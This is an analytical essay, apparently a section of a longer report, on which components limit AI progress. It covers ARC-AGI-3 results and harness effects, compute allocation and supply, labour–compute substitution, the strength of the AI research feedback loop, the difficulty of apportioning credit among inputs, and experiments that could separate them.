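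A low score also does not reveal which component is responsible. GPT-4 scored zero for auditory processing because it could not take in sound, and developers fixed this mostly by training later models on audio. On-the-spot reasoning rose from 0% to 7% after OpenAI began training models to reason before answering, which took new post-training and more compute per answer but left the basic network much the same. Both zeros were fairly easy to correct. Long-term storage is different because the parameters don't change after release, so no amount of extra pretraining could raise the score under these rules. But keeping the parameters fixed is partly a choice, and companies have good reasons for it, since malicious users could teach a model to behave badly if every conversation changed it. The zero for long-term storage is therefore better evidence of what developers have released than of what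 networks can learn.

### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

People have often mistaken a poor score for a permanent limit. ARC-AGI is a series of tests designed to find abilities that most people have but AI lacks. When its second version appeared in March 2025, the leading reasoning systems scored a few per cent. By December, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

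The third version, ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026), is a harder test of learning in unfamiliar situations. It is a set of abstract games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People can solve every game, but the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%. The table shows later results on the hidden games with the standard harness, the software through which a model plays.

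| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

Anyone who concluded in March that such models could not learn the rules of a new game would have been wrong within six months. Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. With a different harness, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. But the number of actions doesn't reflect Astra's enormous amount of prior training or its reasoning between moves.

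The second harness also shows how easily a poor test result can be attributed to the wrong part of a system. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes. The second, designed around OpenAI's own features, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with it. Even with reasoning effort set to none, switching from the standard harness to the second raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The parameters were the same, so most of the failures on the standard harness came from how the system managed its memory. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that improvement to retained reasoning and condensed histories, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as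 38.3%.

The results give mixed support to Marcus's view. Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans, and when it could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and tools for tracking the game. Symbols evidently help, but in the standard test Astra used them without anyone building it a separate symbolic system. LeCun can point out that a grid of coloured squares is very different from the physical world, although Astra did build models that predicted the effects of its actions, an ability he considers essential.

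The results are weak evidence against the arguments of Patel, Sutton and Javed. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they are the kind of repeatable task that Patel expects current training to master. Developers could have built thousands of similar games for practice, but OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to show whether it did. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from more training and how much from new methods. This distinction matters because the switch from LSTMs to transformers shows that a new design can also remove a limit. ARC Prize says the result is not proof of AGI, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

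Most importantly for the dispute about continual learning, Astra's parameters did not change while it played. It learned each game in context, so without saved notes it would start the same game as a beginner the next day. Researchers could test lasting learning by giving a model a long series of games in which later ones build on skills from earlier ones, and periodically retesting the earlier skills. They would also have to decide whether the model may keep its notes, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

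## Would progress stall without more compute?

If current networks lack something, researchers will have to run experiments to find it, and experiments need chips. Training models, generating synthetic data and serving paying users also need chips. If compute stopped growing, this would limit the size of the next model and could also slow the research that makes models better at any given size. How much progress would slow depends largely on whether researchers, human or AI, can make up for the missing chips.

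### Where the compute goes

Final training runs take a small share of a leading developer's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning any training that did not directly affect the parameters of a public product. The estimates for Chinese companies and Olmo 3 are similar.

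These figures leave out the compute used to serve users, which is 44% of OpenAI's total according to an estimate reported by Transformer. Combined, the two estimates would mean that about 6% of OpenAI's compute goes to final training runs and 50% to experiments, though they may not describe the same year. Neither estimate shows how much compute is used to generate training data. For Olmo 3, which is unusually well documented, generating data took more than half as many GPU-hours as all training and development.

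A newer use of compute is running AI agents that help with research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large it has become at any company.

### What limits the supply

The same paper estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a figure of only about 1.3-fold a year for growth in computing performance per dollar. Spending on chips therefore has to grow about 2.5-fold a year to keep up the pace, or nearly 100-fold in five years. No economy could support that for long, a limit Cunningham and colleagues call running out of GDP.

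Electricity may run short before money does. An H100, the standard Nvidia chip for AI in 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts, so 200,000 of them can draw 140 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Data centres that use this much power need grid connections, land and permission. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

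Memory matters most for serving users. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of fast memory. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, and the remaining 500 can hold about 1.6 million tokens of context, at the 320 kilobytes per token mentioned in the previous section. That is enough for around 156 users with 10,000 tokens each, and faster arithmetic would not increase that number. Models that write long chains of reasoning fill this memory sooner, both during reinforcement learning and in use.

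### Why GPT-5 used less

OpenAI's decisions in 2025 show how the uses of compute compete. Each new GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, and continuing the trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain GPT-5. Instead, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's estimate, yet it performed better than that large model, which had disappointed people six months earlier.

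Many commentators concluded that larger pretraining runs had stopped improving models. A weaker claim is that the gains were about as small as scaling laws predict. With the exponent Gundlach's team measured for transformers, ten times the compute cuts avoidable loss by only 19%. Users who wanted better code might hardly notice the difference, especially if a competitor had a smaller model with better post-training.

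Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI did not have enough chips. He estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably for about three months. If 44% of the GPUs were serving users, the run would have taken over 70% of the rest and stopped most experiments. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible". On his account, GPT-5's smaller pretraining run is evidence that compute was scarce, whereas on the first reading it is evidence that more compute would not have helped.

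Training models to reason gave gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs with a tiny fraction of the compute, so a company with limited chips had good reason to do that first. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Epoch AI's researchers thought that post-training compute could not keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than a year, after which very large pretraining runs might become attractive again.

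We can't tell from this case which explanation mattered most, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4.5 in its post-training and in how much compute it used per answer, as well as in pretraining. But the claim that pretraining had stopped producing gains looks weaker after 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's base models started to fall about seven times as fast and Jakub Pachocki credited part of the change to investment in compute. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some observers blame weaker algorithms. Andrew Lohn of CSET said of the choice facing a company with plenty of money, "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

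The old pace of scaling would be hard to resume in any case. Making models 100 times as large every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost four years.

### How much compute does a new idea take?

New ideas may not need all the compute that experiments take up, even though experiments use far more than final runs. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in those models or their predecessors. For each, he added up the FLOP used for experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. The table gives some examples, with speed in teraFLOP per second (trillions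 of FLOP per second, of which an H100 can do about 1,000).

| Innovation | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (teraFLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| The transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training over many GPUs | negligible | 50,000 |

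The experiments that introduced the transformer ran on a single machine with eight GPUs and used about 1/25,000 of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3. A quarter of the innovations took negligible FLOP because they do the same calculation faster and can be checked without training a full model. Some of these still need many chips at once, as ZeRO did.

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible under a cap on each project's compute, whether the cap was the amount used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

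However, compute per innovation rose 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations with negligible FLOP. If that continues, the median compute per innovation will be around 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, about as much as Olmo 3's entire pretraining run, and a cap at that level might then slow progress. Part of the rise may only reflect the hardware available, since researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to.

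The study probably understates how much compute innovation requires in practice. Barnett could count only published experiments that worked, and he left out later tests that showed the method still worked in large models. Those omissions may explain most of the difference between his small numbers and the 90% of research compute that OpenAI used outside final runs. He also gave every innovation equal weight, but a cap that still allowed half of the innovations could have prevented much more or much less than half of the progress. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would have designed experiments that needed less of it and abandoned failures sooner, so his count may exaggerate the effect of a cap.

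### Can researchers replace chips?

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how each company's mix of researchers and compute changed as their relative prices changed. When they measured compute in FLOP, σ was about 2.6, which means labour and compute are good substitutes. They then assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading models of the time, and measured compute by how many such experiments it could run. Under this assumption σ was around zero, which means neither input can replace the other.

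The same history can give both answers. Suppose that over several years, a laboratory's compute per researcher rises tenfold, while the price of a FLOP relative to a researcher's salary falls by a factor of 2.5. Dividing log 10 by log 2.5 gives a σ of 2.5, so the laboratory seems to have responded strongly to the lower price. But if leading models also became ten times as large, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs four times as much relative to a salary. The number of experiments per researcher did not change despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

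If σ is 2.6, enough AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, but if it is zero, extra researchers would add nothing once there were enough to keep the chips busy. Which estimate to use depends on whether small experiments predict what will happen in large models, and the data on four companies cannot show that. The companies may also have bought more compute because they believed in scaling rather than because it got cheaper, which would distort both estimates. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

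Others simply assume a value in between. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so extra labour always helps, but by less and less. With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour. Tadepalli applied the formula to METR's estimate that AI itself caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but research compute is a different quantity. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for that extra compute brings AI's share below half. This result assumes that Anthropic acted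 on the incentive. The extra compute would also be partly a result of better AI, so this is another joint effect with no single right division.

OpenAI's figures fit the view that something other than labour is scarce. Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person as in 2025 and its engineers wrote about seven times as much code, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, but so would larger experiments or agents that use many tokens to little effect. Naam acknowledges that nobody knows how many experiments the researchers would have run with an older model.

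### If the best algorithms need more compute

A developer with fixed compute might be unable to benefit from the best ideas, even with an unlimited supply of them. If future algorithmic improvements depend on scale as much as the switch from LSTMs to transformers did, holding compute fixed would also slow algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version. They replace the usual A × T, in which better algorithms (A) always help whatever the training compute (T), with

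capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then grows to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000, because the better algorithms already existed and lacked only compute. If AI progress works this way, researchers could invent better methods for years and see little gain in capability until they had more chips.

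Small compute budgets also make such methods harder to find. Suppose a new design only matches the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP, but its efficiency relative to the transformer grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did relative to the LSTM. At 10²⁶ FLOP it would be about 190 times as efficient as the transformer. A researcher who tested it only at 10²⁰ FLOP would see no reason to continue. One who also tested it at 10¹⁸ FLOP would find it nearly six times less efficient than the transformer there, and might notice the trend. Small experiments can therefore still lead to these discoveries if the trend continues at larger sizes, but they cannot guarantee that it will.

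Cunningham and colleagues reply that past discoveries may reflect what researchers had reason to look for. While compute was growing quickly, a method that helped only small runs would soon have been obsolete. In principle, people could know exactly which design would lead to superintelligence but have far too little compute to use it. The paper suggests this has not happened because researchers have no incentive to discover algorithms they cannot run and no way to check them. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that suit the compute they have, which economists call directed technical change. Barnett makes a similar point about caps on compute.

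Some evidence suggests that such a search can succeed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Part of this comes from volunteers who compete to train a small model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. Progress toward this fixed, modest target was quick, but GPT-2's training run was much larger than those in Gundlach's experiments, and the volunteers could borrow many ideas from laboratories whose compute was growing.

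AI agents have been less successful on the same problem. METR gave agents a budget to speed up NanoGPT training and compared them with people, who need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Giving AI agents more compute for research may therefore bring rapidly diminishing returns, at least with the agents of mid-2026.

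Tom Davidson thinks limits on compute are less of an obstacle than these arguments might suggest. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which he co-wrote, judges it more likely than not that AI improving its own software would lead to accelerating progress without new chips. It estimates that software could raise effective compute by around 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Even if software improvements weren't enough to sustain the acceleration, AI could still design better chips and then help build more of them, so a shortage of compute would slow the acceleration rather than prevent it.

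That work appeared before Gundlach's experiments. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss scale-dependent algorithms as one thing that might stop the software loop. Tillman also doubts an estimate, based on the Chinchilla formula, of how far efficiency could rise. The estimate implies something like an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's, learning for a million years. His doubt is reasonable, since nobody has tested the formula anywhere near such proportions.

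### How strong is the feedback loop?

AI that is better at research finds better algorithms, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to speed up progress if compute and human staff stay fixed. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been growing about threefold a year. In their model, this means research effort must double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the pace of progress steady, because improvements get harder to find.

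A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For those points to double research productivity, each would have to raise it by roughly 15%. The paper estimates the actual gain per point from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9%. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research productivity by 48%, about half the increase required for the loop.

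Naam estimates that the loop is weaker and would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Such estimates depend heavily on how one measures productivity. Replacing the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with OpenAI's 1.6-fold rise in experiments lowers the result of the other calculation to 3% per point, about a fifth of what the loop would need. This mixes data from two companies, and it somewhat understates the true figure because the rise in experiments took place over a shorter period. Naam still expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

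Both estimates are averages over a period in which AI's usefulness for research was rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. A comparison by Anthropic suggests such a rise. Its 2025 models made better research decisions than human researchers half of the time, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But they assume that efficiency gains work equally well at every scale. If future gains need more compute, as past ones did, the loop is weaker on fixed compute than they calculated.

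If the loop were below the threshold, progress would slow but not stop. In the model, algorithms keep improving on fixed compute, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Companies have so far avoided that slowdown by spending more. Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. METR's view is that nothing would seriously obstruct Anthropic's progress over the next year, but Anthropic's compute is still growing, so this is little evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

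## Why is the limiting component so hard to identify?

METR attributed about 80% of an acceleration at Anthropic to AI, while Tadepalli attributed less than half of the same acceleration to it. Estimates for the other components differ as widely. Better measurements would settle only some of these disagreements, because the components work jointly and developers have increased nearly all of them at the same time.

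### Credit for a joint effect

Suppose a developer improves both a model's recipe and its training data. Better data alone would raise the model's benchmark score by 10 points, a better recipe alone by 5, and both together by 30. If the developer changes the data first, the data adds 10 points and the recipe adds 20. If the recipe changes first, it adds 5 points and the data adds 25. Data's share of the gain is therefore one third or five sixths, depending on the order of the changes, even though the final model is the same.

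The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 17.5 points to data and 12.5 to the recipe. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists the fairness conditions that only this rule meets. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and two factors that contribute equally in every combination must get equal shares. Together, the data and the recipe add 15 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the rule splits those 15 points equally because neither factor produces any of them alone.

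A fair division of credit does not identify the bottleneck. Data has the higher Shapley value here, but a developer that already had the better data would gain 20 points from a better recipe. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example with the formula X₁ + 2 × X₂ × X₃. When each input rises from its average of 0 to 1, each gets a credit of 1, but a further small increase in X₂ or X₃ has twice the effect of the same increase in X₁. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values to conclude that algorithms had been about as important as compute for image classifiers. That result describes past improvement, so it does not show whether a developer would now gain more from better algorithms or from more compute.

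Whether better data and a better recipe have independent effects sometimes depends on the scale researchers use for the score. If the developer's starting score is 3⅓, better data multiplies it by 4, the better recipe by 2.5, and both together by 10, which is 4 × 2.5. The effects are therefore independent on a logarithmic scale, and data gets 60% of the credit whichever improvement comes first. If the starting score is 20, the factors are 1.5, 1.25 and 2.5, so the effects interact even on a logarithmic scale.

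Geneticists have had the same argument about genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar.

Researchers often try to avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation between individuals each factor explains. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which variations exist in the population. Genes may explain all the variation in a trait, yet a simple change in the environment, such as a special diet, could still transform it. Similarly, nearly all leading language models are transformers whose parameters stay fixed after release. These two features explain almost none of the differences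 between the models, but could still limit every one of these models.

Removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. In the first example, suppose half of all developers have the better recipe and a fifth have the better data, independently of each other. The variance of their scores is 74. If every developer got the better data, the variance would rise to 100, because the two recipes' scores differ by 20 points on the better data and by 5 on the old data.

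Some joint effects can be divided cleanly among their causes. Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988) begins with the question of whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can answer because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and forces add. The parameter and data terms of the Chinchilla formula add only roughly in this way, and no similar law gives the separate contribution of the network's design or the quality of the text.

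Lewontin proposed studying the outcome for each combination of genes and environment instead. For AI, this would mean publishing all four scores in the example rather than one percentage. He also warned that finding little interaction within a narrow range does not show that there is little outside it. His warning applies to the experiment with old and new datasets, in which an additive formula explained 88% of the variance in scores but all the runs were small. Detecting an interaction also usually takes many more runs than detecting the average effect of either factor.

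### Inputs that grew together

Models with newer methods have nearly always used more compute and data too, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Suppose each year's models used better methods and ten times as much compute as the last year's, and scored two points higher on a test. We could credit both points to compute, both to methods, or one to each, and all three explanations would fit the scores perfectly. More models that followed the same trend would not help. Researchers need unusual models, such as a large one built with old methods, but companies have little reason to train them.

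Ho and colleagues faced this difficulty when they studied over 200 language models and compared about 90 versions of their formula. The version they chose, in which better methods help equally at every scale, had an R² of about 0.91 when predicting models left out of the fit, where 1 would be perfect. Versions that allowed the benefit of scale to vary scored between 0.88 and 0.91. The researchers could therefore barely tell from the historical data whether progress came from steady invention or from a few inventions whose value grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues later favoured the second explanation. According to Epoch AI's review, small changes to the fitting procedure could also shift most of the gain from more efficient use of data to more efficient use of parameters, although the total gain was more stable.

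Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out another problem with Ho's formula, which assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year. Suppose one developer has ten times as much compute as a rival and methods that are twice as efficient, so it gets the results the rival would get with 20 times its own compute. An analyst who assumes equal methods will credit the whole difference to the extra compute and overestimate its effect. The analyst will then also credit too much of the improvement over time to compute and too little to algorithms. If developers with more compute generally have better methods, algorithmic progress has been faster than the estimate.

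The bias could also go the other way. A developer with much better methods may be able to release the leading model using only a modest amount of data, and then has little reason to use more. If developers with better methods tend to use smaller datasets, analysts will underestimate the benefit of scale and overestimate algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both possibilities using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho's study, with the true improvement in data efficiency set at 45% a year. When the correlation between the quality of developers' methods and dataset size was 0.5, the estimated improvement was 16.5% a year, and when it was −0.5, the estimate was 93%. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which nobody outside the companies knows.

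Some rough evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, the Chinchilla exponent for data, β, is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from past models. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so underestimating β by a factor of nine would overestimate the rate by the same factor. If the same correction applied to the overall estimate of threefold a year, it would fall to about 13% a year.

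That correction is probably too large. Growth of 13% a year would produce a less than fourfold gain between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach's team measured a six- to eightfold gain over the LSTM even in tiny models. Whitfill himself calls his argument for the factor of nine a first pass, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

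One remedy is to compare models that differ only in scale. Ho's later benchmark study did this with Meta's Llama families, but the estimated yearly gain ranged from fourfold to twentyfold depending on the family. Whitfill suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random, or looking for an event that changed developers' compute without changing the quality of their methods. A delayed delivery of chips could be such an event, but a long delay would eventually hold back methods too, because developers use most of their research compute for experiments.

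### What remains after compute is counted

Estimates of algorithmic progress, like economists' estimates of productivity, are residuals. They include everything that the measured inputs do not explain, so two residuals of the same size can have quite different causes.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this has happened with three well-known estimates of AI progress. All three imply that some cost halves every six to eight months, so they seem to confirm each other.

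| Estimate | What became cheaper | Halving time | Byrnes's main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given loss | 8 months | The growing advantage of transformers, plus the Chinchilla correction |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Training to a given level of performance | 6 months | Largely double counting |
| A second study by Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model of a given quality | 7.5 months | Small models trained to imitate ever-better large ones |

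Byrnes uses "double counting" to mean something like the following. A company runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. It doubles the number of chips, and the figure falls to 40% because more chips are harder to connect. Its engineers then write better software and restore it to 60%. The company can now do twice as much calculation as before, but if it records a twofold gain from chips and a 1.5-fold gain from software, it will count a threefold gain. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it, so his reading of Amodei's figure is a guess.

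Byrnes also considered nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months, which is similar to the other rates. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software adapted to the chips and 8 from better data. If his rough figures are right, better learning algorithms account for only a quarter of the reduction on a logarithmic scale.

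The best way to identify the limiting component is to measure each component directly. Nanochat is useful for this because anyone can download it, retrain it on older data and see how much worse it performs. Most commercial models are closed, so outsiders can measure only their overall performance.

These calculations cannot measure some improvements. A model that accepts only text cannot transcribe a recording however much compute it has, so no multiple of compute is equivalent to letting it take in sound. Byrnes likewise says that training on human ratings, long reasoning and tool use were important changes that we cannot really express as gains in efficiency.

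### Loss, benchmarks and real work

Byrnes's factor of 8 for data applies to tests of reasoning and knowledge. Nanochat was trained on educational web pages, which probably help more with such tests than with predicting ordinary text. Byrnes thinks better data in general has improved benchmark scores and performance in applications, but probably not perplexity. Data quality may therefore appear to matter a lot in a study that uses benchmarks but hardly at all in a study of the same models that uses loss on a fixed collection of text.

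The choice of benchmark matters too. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability score. Several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than that score predicted and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A related analysis of nearly the same data found that a second number, which the analyst called "Claudiness", explained much of the variation that the first did not. Models with high Claudiness were good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics. The developer of such a model may need more images to improve its vision and harder programming tasks to improve its coding, but the average score would not show either need.

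Benchmarks also differ from real work. Naam found a 33-fold gap at OpenAI, and a 41-fold gap at Google, between benchmark estimates and the length of tasks that agents complete there. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and each doubling has corresponded to about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap is therefore worth about 25 points, which is more than the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

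Naam also found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. Someone who looks only at benchmarks may conclude that current methods just need more compute, while someone who looks at OpenAI's internal results may conclude that agents lack experience of the organisation or the judgement to handle unclear instructions. Epoch AI's review says that developers' tuning of models for benchmarks should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models do generalise to some extent.

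No single measure of progress suits every purpose, so researchers should define general intelligence before choosing how to test for it. If more compute improves loss, benchmark scores and performance at work, the choice of measure matters less. If it improves only one of them, anyone who claims that compute is the bottleneck should specify which one.

### Small experiments and private results

Researchers outside the large companies can usually afford only small experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An idea can also fail in a small model and work in a large one. Training on human ratings or long reasoning would probably have done little for a model like GPT-2, but both became very important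 by the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Byrnes thinks the error in Kaplan's scaling rule lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. Small tests can also understate how well modern methods work, because developers designed these methods for large models and had little reason to make them work well in small ones.

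Tests at several scales can reveal such trends, but outside researchers often cannot afford to test a large enough range. For instance, Gundlach's study of whether compute limits progress used small ablations because the project was short of compute, according to Epoch AI's review.

The companies with enough chips for larger tests publish few of the results. Anthropic's safety policy gives an estimate of a threefold yearly efficiency gain from better post-training. This is the main estimate that Epoch AI's reviewer knows of, but Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning. Secrecy also makes Whitfill's problem harder to solve, because his correction requires commercially valuable information about the quality of each developer's methods.

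Outside investigators can examine a company's private evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, but readers cannot check their conclusions if the company removes the most important parts. Companies can also publish figures voluntarily, as OpenAI did with monthly success rates for its research agents and Google DeepMind later did with a similar chart for one period. These figures help track what agents can do, but they do not show how much a company would gain from more chips, data or staff, which researchers need to know to study bottlenecks.

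### Experiments that could separate the components

Ho and colleagues describe an unusually direct comparison of software and hardware progress in another part of computer science. In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider studied SAT solvers, programs that work out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They ran 2019 solvers on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, which suggests that about two decades of better software helped as much as two decades of better hardware. Showing whether the benefit of better software depends on the hardware would also require results for old solvers on old machines and new solvers on new ones.

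A similar experiment in AI could, for example, train each of three networks on each of three datasets at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, with three runs of each combination. That would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as Olmo 3's pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour and the same efficiency as that pretraining, the runs would cost between $5 million and $6 million. Researchers would also have to pay for searches to find good settings for each combination, since an old network might otherwise do badly just because its settings suited smaller runs.

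This experiment would show whether new data and new networks make each other more effective and whether the gains change with scale. But its largest runs would use only a thousandth of the compute of the largest commercial runs. It also could not measure the value of a network that nobody has invented or data that nobody has collected, so it could not rule out a missing ability.

Another approach is to change one input and keep the rest fixed. In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits. He modernised the training methods but kept the original size, and the error rate fell by 60%. The original network had evidently not reached the best performance possible at its size, but this does not show whether a larger network or more data would have helped even more.

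A company could study its own research by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, and it could do the same with expert-made data. Random assignment would solve Whitfill's problem, because better teams would be no more likely than others to get extra chips. But teams in the same company copy each other's discoveries, which would reduce the measured differences between them. An experiment of a few months would also be too short to show how researchers respond to a lasting shortage by looking for methods that need less of the scarce input. The results might not apply to a company with a different mix of staff, data and chips.

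Either kind of experiment is more convincing if researchers state their predictions first. Hoffmann's team did something close to this when it used smaller experiments to design Chinchilla and then tested it against Gopher. The table lists possible tests of some current claims.

| Claimed bottleneck | Experiment | Support for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Improve the data but keep the network and training compute the same | A larger gain than from spending the same money on compute | A gain that disappears in larger models |
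| Research compute | Give teams more chips but no more staff | More discoveries that work in large models | More experiments but no more discoveries |
| Human expertise | Train one model on tasks built by experts and another on tasks built by AI | The first model does better at unfamiliar work | The two models do equally well |
| Lasting learning | Let one copy of a model update its parameters during months of work, and let another keep only notes | The first copy becomes clearly more capable | The copy with notes does equally well |

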